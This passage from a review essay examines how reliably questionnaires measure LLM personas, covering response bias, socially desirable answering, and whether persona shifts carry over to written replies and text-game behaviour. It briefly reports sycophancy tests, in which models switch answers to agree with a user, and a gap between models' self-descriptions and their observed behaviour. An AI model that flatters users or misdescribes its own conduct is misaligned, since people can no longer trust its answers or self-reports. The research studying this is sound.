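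Personas had mixed effects on variability. In the separate comparisons, only the schizophrenia profile was significantly more variable than the assistant, although the study's summary attributes higher variability to "misaligned personas". The antisocial profile was not significantly more variable (p = .26), and the monk and the teacher were less variable. Both the increase and the decreases are hard to interpret. Disorganized speech is a diagnostic criterion for schizophrenia, so erratic answers may be in character. A monk who rates every nasty statement 1 has little room to vary, whether or not he has a stable trait.

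Rewording the questions added to the variability in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not reliably in smaller ones. Similarly, Schwager and colleagues found that Qwen3 14B was unusually sensitive to item wording, while smaller models in the same family were not. This sensitivity may come from distinguishing meanings more finely rather than from a defect. For example, someone can have a lot to say without being talkative, so a model that distinguishes the two should sometimes give different answers.

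Tosato and colleagues found that, with the assistant persona, answers varied more when OpenAI's gpt-oss models reasoned at greater length, and when Qwen3, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1) reasoned at all. The models apparently justified their answers differently from run to run. Whether reasoning also makes the gap between two personas less stable is unknown.

Other studies found more stability. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) varied instructions, wording, language, option labels and option order in 2,500 combinations, and concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro answered the BFI consistently. In *CAPE* (2025), question order hardly changed the personality profiles of the same two GPT models, but it changed those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B a lot, especially when questions were grouped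 by trait. Studies probably disagree partly because they measure different things. A BFI trait score averages eight to ten items, so it can stay stable while individual answers change. But the models clearly differ in stability too, and all those tested in these two studies are old.

### Stable averages, unstable details

Factor analysis needs stable correlations as well as stable averages, because the loadings come from correlations. Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, had GPT-4o answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as an American and as a Chinese-American, and compared the trait scores with the pattern of correlations within each completed questionnaire. Yuan's measure, which apparently reflects how well each distinguishes the personas, fell 21% for the trait scores when the question order was randomized and 42% for the correlation pattern when the orders were mismatched.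 When the questionnaires shared an order, the correlation pattern recovered to 84%, above the 76% for the trait scores.

Yuan concludes that the correlations are not intrinsic to the persona and depend on the order of the questions. This fits Hyland and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o-mini's answers correlated only when it could see its earlier ones. In an invariance test, two persona conditions with different question orders could therefore have different loadings because of the order rather than the personas. Using the same order for both conditions avoids this, but the shared loadings may then partly reflect that order. It seems wise to repeat the analysis with a second order, or to ask every item in a fresh conversation.

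The questions a persona answers correctly can also change while its average accuracy hardly moves. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave 41 personas, such as a biologist, a lawyer and a religious person, about 5,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, cultural norms and social situations. They tested five Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters in 48 settings, combining four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of posing the question and three temperatures. In Qwen2.5 7B, a persona's accuracy typically differed by one percentage point between two settings. But of the questions a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered only 42% correctly in all 48.

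The 42% is less alarming than it sounds, because a model with a 98% chance of answering a question correctly in each setting would be right in all 48 only 38% of the time. Guerra-Solano and Li also found that the best and worst personas changed when they switched from a stable setting to an unstable one, which is more worrying for persona research. How the question was posed mattered more than the temperature or the phrasing of the persona, much as the task instruction did for Schwager and colleagues. However, these questions have right answers, and findings about a persona's accuracy in chemistry may not apply to its values, such as concern for security.

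### Separating the trait from response bias

Averaging removes random instability but not response bias, which is a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the item. Without reverse-keyed items, this bias looks just like a trait.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two with a short equation:

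> answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The key is +1 for a normal, forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A high level of the trait therefore raises the answers to forward items and lowers the answers to reverse items, whereas bias raises or lowers both. Averaging over the noise gives a forward mean of trait + bias and a reverse mean of 2 × midpoint − trait + bias. Half the difference between the two means isolates the trait, and half their sum isolates the bias:

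> trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2
>
> bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models without any persona, 46 of them open-weight and 10 proprietary, including GPT-5.4, Claude and Grok 4.2 models. They treated each model as one respondent and compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people.

People who agreed more with the forward neuroticism items tended to agree less with the reverse ones, a correlation of −.82. Among the models, the correlation was +.68. Under the equation, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% between models. The models' correlations stayed positive when Meyer and colleagues excluded the five models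 that gave every item the same rating.

The bias runs in both directions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" on logic questions and others towards "no". Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight ones in Meyer and colleagues' study, with average bias scores across instruments of 0.23 and 0.48 respectively. The average person scored 0.09.

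These percentages describe differences between models and can't be applied to differences between personas. Each percentage depends on how much the trait varies as well as on how large the bias is. Developers train most chat models to be agreeable, conscientious assistants, so the trait may not vary much between them. Suppose the variance of the bias is 0.25 and that of the trait is only 0.05. Bias then accounts for 0.25/0.30, or 83%, of the combined variance. If a researcher gives one model very different personas and the trait variance rises to 1.0, the same amount of bias accounts for 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A model could therefore have a serious bias at baseline and still produce persona shifts that mostly reflect the trait.

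Whether it does so is an empirical matter, and the equation makes it easy to check. Suppose a model without a persona averages 3 on both the forward and the reverse items of a five-point scale. The table shows three possible results of adding a persona:

| Result | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait shift | Bias shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias only | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
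| Both | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A questionnaire with only forward items would show the same one-point shift in the first two rows and a two-point shift in the last row, where half of the shift is bias.

The label "bias" is a little too specific here, because the half-sum shows only that the two kinds of items moved unequally, not why. A persona might raise the forward items by two points because they share a word with the prompt, and leave the reverse items unchanged. The means would again be 5 and 3, but the cause would be differential item functioning (DIF) rather than a habit of agreeing.

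Some evidence suggests that this kind of inconsistency persists when models simulate people. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), survey respondents simulated by a Qwen model contradicted themselves on opposed personality statements at a rate of 0.24, compared with 0.08 for people. The same model came closest to the human distribution of ratings in another set of personality data, so a good match on single items didn't guarantee consistent answers to opposite ones.

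### What centring can repair

Every item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes someone who holds the value it measures. None is reverse-keyed, so PVQ answers can't be used to calculate the half-difference and half-sum for security or benevolence.

Reliability coefficients are little help here. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 personality and risk instruments and found that the models' apparent reliability depended almost entirely on the proportion of reverse-keyed items, with a correlation of −.95. Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but it was negative on balanced instruments, reaching −.52 on one behavioural task. A high alpha on the PVQ could therefore come from bias, at least when the respondents are different models.

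The PVQ provides a partial check for personas that agree with everything, because it measures values that conflict. Such a persona will raise security and stimulation together, which should not happen in a coherent set of values. If the persona adds one point to all 21 ratings, centring them on their mean removes the whole effect.

That's as far as the repair goes. Other kinds of bias survive centring:

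- **The scale runs out.** Suppose a model rates the two security items 5 and 6 and everything else 3, and a persona again adds a point wherever the six-point scale has room. Security rises by 0.5 and the overall average by 0.95. The centred security score falls by 0.45, as if the persona cared less about safety.
- **One option attracts answers.** Suppose a persona raises both security ratings from 3 to 5 and leaves the other 19 at 3, for a centred score of 1.81. If a preference for the option labelled 5 pulls every answer halfway towards it, security stays at 5 and the others rise to 4. The centred score is now 0.90, half its former size.

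Strack and Dobewall analysed answers to the 21-item scale from 33 countries with a factor model instead of centring them. The model divides the variation into acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, and two value axes. Applied to personas, it would show how much of a shift lies in the acquiescence part and how much on the axes. But Borg and Bardi's objection to centring applies here too, since the acquiescence part may reflect strong convictions.

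An easier experiment would be to reverse the answer scale. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* tried this in 2023 with ChatGPT and Llama 2 and found that personality scores depended on the order of the options or the direction of the scale, although earlier research had found that people's scores do not. In Meyer and colleagues' study, reversing the whole scale made little difference to the link between reverse keying and reliability. They suggest reversing it for only half the items, which nobody seems to have tried. On the PVQ, 6 would then mean "very much like me" for some items and "not like me at all" for others. This would expose a model's preference for high numbers, but not a tendency to rate every described person as similar to itself.

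However, response bias is unlikely to explain the circular pattern that Rozen and colleagues found in centred scores. Centring removes uniform agreement, and there is no reason to expect a preference for one answer option to follow the circle. Bias could have changed the size of the shifts, but something about the content of the items must have produced the pattern.

### Giving the admirable answer

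Social desirability bias is harder to detect because it depends on an item's content. A model with this bias agrees that it is kind and disagrees that it is rude. Its mean on forward-keyed agreeableness items rises and its mean on reverse-keyed items falls, so the equation treats the whole change as a change in the trait. Meyer and colleagues note this limitation of their own method.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and gave them to nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered as each persona twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a really good impression. The difference between the two sets of answers measures the effect of trying to look good.

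The personas answered the same 60 statements in two formats. They rated each statement on a seven-point scale, and they also saw the statements in 30 pairs and indicated which was more accurate and by how much. Each pair combined two different traits, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its two statements almost equally desirable. One pair, for example, set respecting others against remaining calm under pressure, so a persona couldn't look good by agreeing with both.

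With ordinary ratings, the good-impression instruction moved all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 were significant. The contrast is striking, though the effect sizes divide the average shift by its variation between personas, so a small shift that is nearly the same for every persona can count as large.

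A format could achieve this by being insensitive to everything, including the persona. Okada and colleagues checked for this by correlating the estimated traits with the profiles they had assigned. The correlations were generally lower for the pairs than for the ratings, but in most models they were still .50 or above. Part of the drop may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. So in these fairly recent proprietary models, persona differences in personality mostly remained under a format that prevented most of the flattering answers. However, the personas consisted of trait adjectives with words such as "very" and "a bit", which makes the right answers easy to work out in either format.

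Nobody appears to have built a version of the PVQ with pairs matched in this way. It would be especially useful for personas such as nurses and teachers, whose stereotypes are admirable. If a nurse persona raises benevolence scores on the ordinary PVQ, the prompt may have made the model favor admirable answers in general. But that general tendency would not explain why the persona also prefers benevolent statements to equally admirable ones about independence or tolerance, if it does.

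Unflattering personas already provide a simpler check for bias toward socially desirable answers. Hyland and colleagues' reversed benevolence persona lowered GPT-4o-mini's benevolence score, and the antisocial profile in PERSIST raised scores on undesirable traits. This bias would have pushed the scores the other way.

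## Do questionnaire shifts appear in realistic replies?

People mostly ask language models for advice, ideas or information, and rarely to rate themselves on a six-point scale. If a persona changes a stable trait, the change should also appear in the model's replies to ordinary requests. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this for values. A 2026 revision, retitled *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, adds an experiment on item wording and a check against human data.

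### How the study scores a reply

The replies come from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries. Some are messages to chatbots, and others are personal dilemmas from Reddit and the Dear Abby advice column. Each query has five ready-made replies, for a total of 520.

To find out which values a reply expresses, the dataset's developers had 681 participants rate how similar the replies were to their own thinking. Each reply received about 46 ratings. The participants also filled in the 21-item PVQ and a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. A reply got a security tag, for example, if participants' security scores correlated with their similarity ratings for that reply at .30 or more. The procedure produced 286 value tags and 228 trait tags, and a single reply could have several.

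A tag therefore depends on who agrees with a reply, and the trait may not be apparent from the wording. For example, one item tagged for agreeableness is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and it contains no word such as "kind" or "forgiving".

Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to answer a query with each ready-made reply, so the models wrote no replies themselves. A model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply, and the reply's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. For example, a reply of 60 tokens, each with a probability of 7%, scores about −160. A model's benevolence score is the average score of the replies tagged for benevolence, taken first within each query and then across queries.

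The method requires access to token probabilities, so the study used eight open-weight models: Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), Qwen3 (30B and 235B) and OpenAI's gpt-oss (20B and 120B).

Even without a persona, the values and personality traits measured from replies differed from those measured by questionnaires. When Song and colleagues ranked the ten values for each model, the rankings from the 40-item and 21-item PVQ correlated at .74 on average. The ranking from the replies correlated with these at only .31 and .28. For the Big Five, two questionnaires correlated at .77, but the replies correlated with them at .26 and .11. After adjusting for reply length, the replies' correlations with the two PVQ rankings fell to −.04 and −.16.

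Replies tagged for the same value also had little in common. On the PVQ-40, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with the 23% that randomly shuffled labels would explain. In the replies, the tagged value explained only 3.8%, slightly less than the 4.0% that shuffled labels would explain.

### Eight demographic personas

Song and colleagues tested personas using short prompts for four pairs of opposite personas. One prompt told the model that it was female and should think, behave and talk accordingly. They ran the test on seven models, leaving out Gemma 3 4B, which often failed to answer under a persona.

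The human reference was Round 11 of the European Social Survey, with 37,398 usable respondents. For each real group, the researchers calculated the differences between its ten centred value scores and those of the whole sample. They then used the cosine to compare these ten differences with the models' ten average shifts. The cosine has the same formula as Tucker's congruence coefficient and is −1 if the two sets are opposite.

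| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | .68 | .42 | −.59 |
| Female | .06 | .13 | .62 |
| Aged 20–39 | .95 | .60 | −.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | .89 | .82 | .05 |
| Right-wing | .70 | .69 | −.69 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .78 | .65 |
| Below university | .53 | .71 | −.40 |
| University or above | .10 | −.42 | .35 |
| Mean | .60 | .47 | −.03 |

Eight personas and ten values give 80 shifts. Of these, 62 matched the direction of the human difference on the PVQ-40, 55 on the PVQ-21, and 40 in the replies. Guessing would match 40 on average.

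The questionnaire shifts were also much too large. Relative to the spread of the ten values within a profile, the average shift was 0.67 on the PVQ-40 and 0.71 on the PVQ-21, compared with 0.20 in people and 0.37 in the replies. Some of the worst exaggeration occurred with political personas. Real right-wing respondents scored 0.12 points lower on universalism than the whole sample, while the right-wing persona lowered the models' universalism score on the PVQ-40 by 2.47 points.

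Song and colleagues call the shifts in the replies directionally incoherent, and conclude that questionnaires overestimate how well models can express the values of a demographic group. They may well be right, but the mean of −.03 is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

In the human data, men and women differ from the whole sample in opposite directions, because together they make up the sample. So if the male and female personas shifted the replies in the same way, one would match its human group and the other would mismatch by about as much. The cosines of −.59 and .62 fit this pattern. The average shifts in the study's appendix confirm that the two personas had similar effects, with a cosine of about .92 between their shifts. The cosines for the other pairs are .86 (age), .93 (politics) and .89 (education). All eight personas raised benevolence, universalism and self-direction, and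 lowered achievement, power, stimulation and tradition. When opposite personas share most of their effect, the mean cosine between personas and their human groups must be near zero, and about half of the directions must match.

The shared effect may have little to do with values. If any persona prompt made each token of a ready-made reply 10% less probable, perhaps by making a different style more likely, a 60-token reply would lose 6.3 points and an 80-token reply would lose 8.4. After centring, values whose tagged replies are short would then seem to rise. Benevolence had the highest score of the ten values in seven of the eight models before any persona, as it would if its replies were short. Song and colleagues adjusted for length when they compared profiles without personas, but they report no such adjustment for the persona test.

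Comparing opposite personas with each other would remove whatever they share and avoid a mismatch in baselines, since the human differences are measured from the average European and the models' shifts from a default assistant. The appendix allows only a rough version of this comparison, because it rescales each persona's shift in the replies to the same length. Subtracting one persona's rescaled shift from its opposite's gives cosines with the human contrasts of about .08 for gender, −.05 for age, −.62 for politics and −.09 for education. So the human pattern still doesn't appear, and for politics the replies seem to differ in the opposite direction from people.

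These are averages over seven models, which mostly didn't shift in the same direction. Six or more of them did so in only 14 of the 80 cases, and chance alone would produce 10 on average. A few models with large shifts could dominate the averages.

### Can a model tell what an item measures?

Song and colleagues attribute the gap to construct cues. A questionnaire item often reveals what it measures, so a model can work out how a right-wing or elderly person ought to answer. That would be enough to pass a test within one questionnaire, as shown by the simple program that rated each item's relevance to security. A model writing a reply about a cinema outing has far fewer of these cues.

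To measure the cues, the researchers showed seven models an item and the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a model picks out all the right items and no others. The mean F1 was .69 on the PVQ-40 and .83 on the 44-item BFI, but only .09 on Value Portrait. A program that compares the meanings of texts and uses none of the tested models matched 77–81% of the questionnaire items to the right value or trait, but only 11–26% of the Value Portrait replies.

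This doesn't prove that the models use the cues. So Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and the BFI to describe concrete behaviour. An item about living in secure surroundings became one about double-checking the locks and preferring quiet streets. "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings the construct explained before and after, averaged over the eight models:

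| | Original | Rewritten | Shuffled labels | Models in which it fell | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | .492 | .241 | .093 | 8 of 8 | .004 |
| PVQ-40 | .526 | .432 | .231 | 5 of 8 | .078 |

Removing cues halved the structure on the BFI, but the evidence for values is only suggestive. One reason may be that the rewriting left many cues in place, since the models' F1 fell only from .70 to .63 on the PVQ-40, compared with .85 to .68 on the BFI.

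Besides changing the cues, the rewriting made the items narrower, because they now ask about concrete behaviours instead of general concerns. The rewritten security items include labelling every jar in the kitchen, wanting more spending on the army and police, and keeping a well-stocked medicine cabinet. Many people would agree with one of these and not the others, so human answers might become less consistent too. Song and colleagues report no human answers to the rewritten items. However, the rewritten questionnaires agreed better with the replies than the originals did, which supports their explanation. The rank correlation rose from .31 to .42 for values and from .26 to .46 for traits.

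The rewritten PVQ would be a good test for personas, but the study used it only on models without personas. The right-wing persona's 2.47-point drop in universalism should shrink on an item about cycling instead of driving if it depends on cues, and mostly remain if it reflects a broader change.

### What could the replies have detected?

A null result is uninformative if the replies don't reflect values. Song and colleagues checked whether they do by deriving the tags from half of the human raters and applying them to the other half's average ratings. The tagged value explained 8.4% of the variation in these ratings, against 2.3% expected by chance. The same tags explained 2.2% of the variation in the models' probabilities. The tags therefore carry some information about values that the probabilities don't reflect. For the Big Five traits, the tags explained 3.2% of the variation in human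 ratings, against 1.8% expected by chance. This difference was not statistically significant, so the trait results lack this support.

Even for values, people's questionnaires barely predicted their ratings of individual replies. The partial correlation was .06, so values explained less than half a percent of the remaining variation. Chance probably produced many of the tags. With 46 raters, a reply unrelated to a value still has about a 2% chance of reaching a correlation of .30. Testing 520 replies against ten values means 5,200 tests, so around 110 of the 286 tags could be accidental. Accidental tags would dilute any effect of a persona. They may also explain part of the models' low F1, because no one can recognize a value that a reply doesn't express.

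Shifts are even harder to detect with demographic personas, because real groups differ little in their values and a persona that imitated its group perfectly would barely change the replies. A prompt that names a value, like Rozen and colleagues' anchors, requires a much larger change, so it would be a better test of transfer.

The ready-made replies may also be unlike anything the model would write. Song and colleagues sampled ten replies per query from each model and ranked them with the five ready-made ones by probability. The best ready-made reply typically came first in both gpt-oss models, but 11th in both Gemma 3 models, below all ten of the model's own. A persona could therefore change what a Gemma 3 model writes without changing the relative probability of five replies it would almost never give. The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't show how values appear in free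 text, and that their claims rest on a single dataset.

The replies do reflect other changes to a model, such as instruction tuning. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning changed the reply-based value profile in similar ways, with an average cosine of .78 between the pairs' changes. But these changes had no consistent relation to the same models' changes on the PVQ-40 (average cosine −.10). Reply length could also account for some of the similarity between pairs here.

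### Prompted traits in social media posts

An earlier study, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), found that personality shifts on a questionnaire carried over strongly to free text. Its prompts combined 104 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "irresponsible", with words such as "a bit" and "extremely" to set each Big Five trait at nine levels. Adding 50 short biographies gave 2,250 personas. Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o each took a 300-item personality questionnaire and wrote social media posts under these personas. An existing research tool then estimated personality from the posts.

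The trait level set in the prompt correlated strongly with the level in the posts, at .68 to .82 depending on the model. The weakest single correlation was .47, for openness in Flan-PaLM. Questionnaire scores correlated with the posts at .67 on average, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people.

The prompts ran from one extreme of a trait to the other, and a wide range raises a correlation, so the higher figure doesn't mean that a model's questionnaire is more informative than a person's. Suppose a post's score is 0.41 times the trait plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the trait also has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is .38. If prompts spread the trait to a standard deviation of 2.2, the same relationship gives a correlation of .67.

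Still, these personas clearly affected something other than ratings. Three differences from the study by Song and colleagues could explain why:

- The prompts described the trait itself, often in extreme terms, so the model didn't have to infer it from an age or a political label.
- The models wrote their own text, and the test didn't depend on the probability of somebody else's sentences.
- A social media post invites its writer to show some personality. Under prompts for extreme neuroticism, Flan-PaLM's most frequent words included "nervous", "stressed" and "depressed", which are close to the kind of adjective that the prompts contained.

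The models are a less likely explanation. Three of the four models are older than any that Song and colleagues tested, and GPT-4o did about as well as the others. But no study has run both kinds of persona on both kinds of outcome in the same model, so we don't know how much the prompt and the task each contribute. Serapio-García and colleagues note that their task involved only single, separate requests.

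### Agreeable personas and moral dilemmas

Explicit trait prompts had much less effect when the task didn't invite the model to present itself. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a persona high in either agreeableness or self-regulation (self-control in pursuit of goals). The models included several Llama and Qwen models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With each persona, the models filled in personality questionnaires and did one behavioural task.

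The agreeableness task measured sycophancy. The model responded to a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then saw it again with a conflicting opinion from the user. A model that changed its answer to agree with the user counted as sycophantic. The self-regulation task was a card game in which the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones.

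Han and colleagues then tested how well each score predicted whether the model had a persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of the agreeable persona by roughly 37 to 81, depending on the prompt's wording. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 0.95 to 1.38. For the self-regulation persona, the same increase multiplied the odds by 9 to 18 for the questionnaire score and by 0.87 to 1.22 for the card game score. One of the sycophancy results was statistically significant, but none of the card game results were.

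The contrast is large, though the tasks are an imperfect match for the traits. An agreeable person can listen to a conflicting view on a moral dilemma and politely keep their own. Personality questionnaires also usually predict people's behaviour on a single task only weakly. Han and colleagues report only personas that raise the two traits, and they found that instruction tuning already makes models describe themselves as more agreeable. Serapio-García and colleagues covered both ends of each trait, which gave behaviour more room to change.

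Even on the questionnaires, the personas shifted traits other than the one they targeted. The self-regulation persona raised conscientiousness more than it raised self-regulation, and it lowered agreeableness and openness. This shift did not follow the pattern in the models' default answers, where self-regulation was positively associated with both agreeableness and openness.

### Self-description without a persona

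People often cite a second result from the same paper in this debate, but it concerns models under default prompts. Across five tasks, only about 24% of the associations between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in humans. For Qwen3 235B, 82% of all associations went in that direction, which is better than chance.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* doesn't vary the persona either. It tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated itself on behaviour typical of chatbots, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and also answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times. Human raters scored a sample of these answers.

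Self-descriptions and human ratings correlated at .09 on average over five traits, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Raters could see that some models were more guarded than others, and their scores agreed well with those of language-model judges (.63). But the models' ratings of their own guardedness correlated with the human ratings at −.14. Verbosity was a partial exception at .40, although with only 25 models its confidence interval included zero.

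These correlations compare different models, so they can't show whether a persona would change both a single model's self-description and its behaviour. However, they show that the gap exists in fairly recent proprietary models, at least without a persona. The persona experiments by Song, Serapio-García, Han and their colleagues all used models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody has established whether their results hold for current frontier models.

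In the 25-model study, models' self-descriptions of responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user) correlated at .53 with scores from language-model judges but at only .18 with scores from people who rated a sample of the same answers. Researchers who repeat the persona experiments with free text and use only language-model judges could therefore conclude that a persona's questionnaire shift carries over to its writing when human readers would notice little change.

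## Does the shift carry over when the scenario changes?

A persona's effect could easily change between questionnaires and written replies because the two differ in so many ways. A more controlled test gives the model the same decisions every time and changes only the story around them. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games for this purpose in *The Story Shapes the Agent*. In one, a student traces a disease outbreak on a tropical island. In another, a support engineer looks for a fault in a company's computer systems, and in the third, a detective investigates a diamond theft from a Victorian mansion.

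Every game has four stages and four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test and moving to another place. The model can consult each source only once per stage, and only its answer carries over to the next stage.

The ten personas describe learning styles. For example, one skims and trusts first impressions, one reads slowly and persists, and one prefers to learn through conversation. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters played each persona three times in seven versions of each game, totaling 1,890 sessions.

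The story had a large effect. These are the shares of GPT-4o's actions, with moves making up the rest:

| | Disease outbreak | Computer fault | Diamond theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Testing | 6% | 7% | 19% |

The other two models behaved similarly. Some of this behavior made sense, since all three models tended to do better in the computer game when they read more. But GPT-4o tended to do worse in the outbreak game when it talked more (r = −.29).

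For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize the personas from their behaviour, a task where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Its accuracy was about 32% within one story, but 10.4% when it was trained on one story and tested on another.

Neither of these results measures transfer directly, although both look bad for it. Suppose a neutral persona spends 30% of its actions talking in the outbreak game and 5% in the computer game, while a sociable persona spends 40% and 15%. The sociable persona adds 10 points in both games, so its effect carries over perfectly. But the difference between games is 25 points, so the game explains 6.25 times as much variance as the persona (25²/10²). People's behaviour also varies more between contexts than between individuals, according to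 *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026).

The classifier may have failed for the same reason. If it learns from the outbreak game that a sociable persona talks 40% of the time, it won't recognize the same persona when it talks 15% of the time. In four of the six pairs of training and test stories, it assigned more than 70% of the sessions to a single persona, as we would expect if the new story had shifted all the personas' behavior in the same direction.

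### Order, direction and size

"The persona transfers" can mean that several personas keep their ranking, that one persona's shift keeps its direction, or that the shift keeps its size. The table gives invented security scores for three personas in a first scenario and three possible results in a second scenario.

| | No persona | Artist | Nurse | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
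| Order survives, direction doesn't | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Direction survives, order doesn't | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Order and direction survive, size doesn't | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

In the second row, the soldier still scores highest of the three personas, but the new scenario raises the no-persona score so much that all three personas now lower it. A study that only correlates the personas' scores between scenarios would find a perfect correlation in this row and the last. A study that only checks whether each persona raises security would find that the shift carries over in the last two rows.

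Whether the order, direction or size of a shift has to carry over depends on the use. A pollster who wants to know whether soldiers worry more than artists needs the order of the personas to hold across scenarios. A developer who adds a cautious persona to an agent needs the direction to hold, and probably a good part of the size, because a shift that shrinks to almost nothing won't keep the agent from making a bad payment.

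### The behavioural consistency index

To remove the story's overall effect, Wang and colleagues described each persona's behaviour in a game by 16 features, such as the share of actions spent talking or the number of places visited. They standardized each feature within each game, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the ten personas. The index is then the average correlation between a persona's 16 scores in one game and its scores in another:

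> consistency = [r(outbreak, computer) + r(outbreak, theft) + r(computer, theft)] / 3

A persona that stands out in the same ways in every game scores close to 1. The index measures the pattern of a persona's deviations, not their size, because a correlation doesn't change if every deviation shrinks by half. The index also compares personas only with one another, not with a model that has no persona.

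The sociable persona had the highest average, .44, and a persona that focuses on the big picture had the lowest, −.13. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels, 5% of the results exceeded .33. Whether a persona's shift carried over depended heavily on the model. Five personas exceeded .33 in Llama, where the sociable one scored .80, but none did in GPT-4o, where the highest score was .28. A decisive persona scored .73 in Llama and −.15 in the open-weight OpenAI model.

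Wang and colleagues report that keeping only the five most consistent personas doubled the classifier's accuracy in a new story to 21%. Guessing among five personas would be right 20% of the time, so having fewer to choose from may explain much of the gain, although five randomly chosen personas reached only 13.1%, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

### Personas that name an action

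Wang and colleagues use behavioural anchors to explain why some personas are more consistent. A behavioural anchor is a feature on which a persona deviates from the average by more than 0.3 standard deviations, in the same direction, in all three games (it is unrelated to the anchor items in a DIF analysis). In Llama, the sociable persona had six anchors, apparently because a preference for conversation translates directly into talking. The big-picture persona had none, and no action in the games corresponds to seeing the big picture.

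The number of anchors accounted for 65% of the variation in consistency across the 30 model-persona combinations. This relationship is partly due to how the two measures are calculated. Both use the same 16 features, and a persona that deviates in the same direction everywhere will tend to score high on both.

A better test changes the words of the prompt. The sociable persona originally preferred learning through "conversation and discussion". In the rewritten version it valued "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". GPT-4o played each version in 63 sessions:

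| Correlation between games | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and computer | −.23 | −.18 |
| Outbreak and theft | .13 | −.02 |
| Computer and theft | .76 | .22 |
| Consistency index | .22 | .01 |

The paper's summary reports this as a 95% drop, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The original index of .22 was already below the .33 that shuffled labels can produce, and most of the drop comes from one pair of games. A bootstrap analysis puts the true drop between .04 and .38. The rewritten persona is also much harder to understand, as well as more abstract. The original prompt included a reminder at each stage to start with conversations, which is practically an instruction to choose that action.

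The rewritten persona still talked more than the average persona in all three games, but its lead shrank by 61% in the outbreak and computer games and by 79% in the theft game.

For a second persona, which tries to cover every source once, removing the action words reduced the index by 57%, from .86 to .37. The starting value of .86 is puzzling because the paper elsewhere reports an index of about zero for this persona in GPT-4o.

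The number of action words in a prompt did not reliably predict transfer either. The persona that covers every source has four such words but ranked ninth in consistency, probably because those words point to every kind of action at once. The persona that skims has none but ranked second.

The effect of direct orders also depended on the scenario. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to one kind of action, that share rose in eight of nine cases, but it still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between games. The exception was the order to run tests in the theft game, where the model already ran more tests than in the other games.

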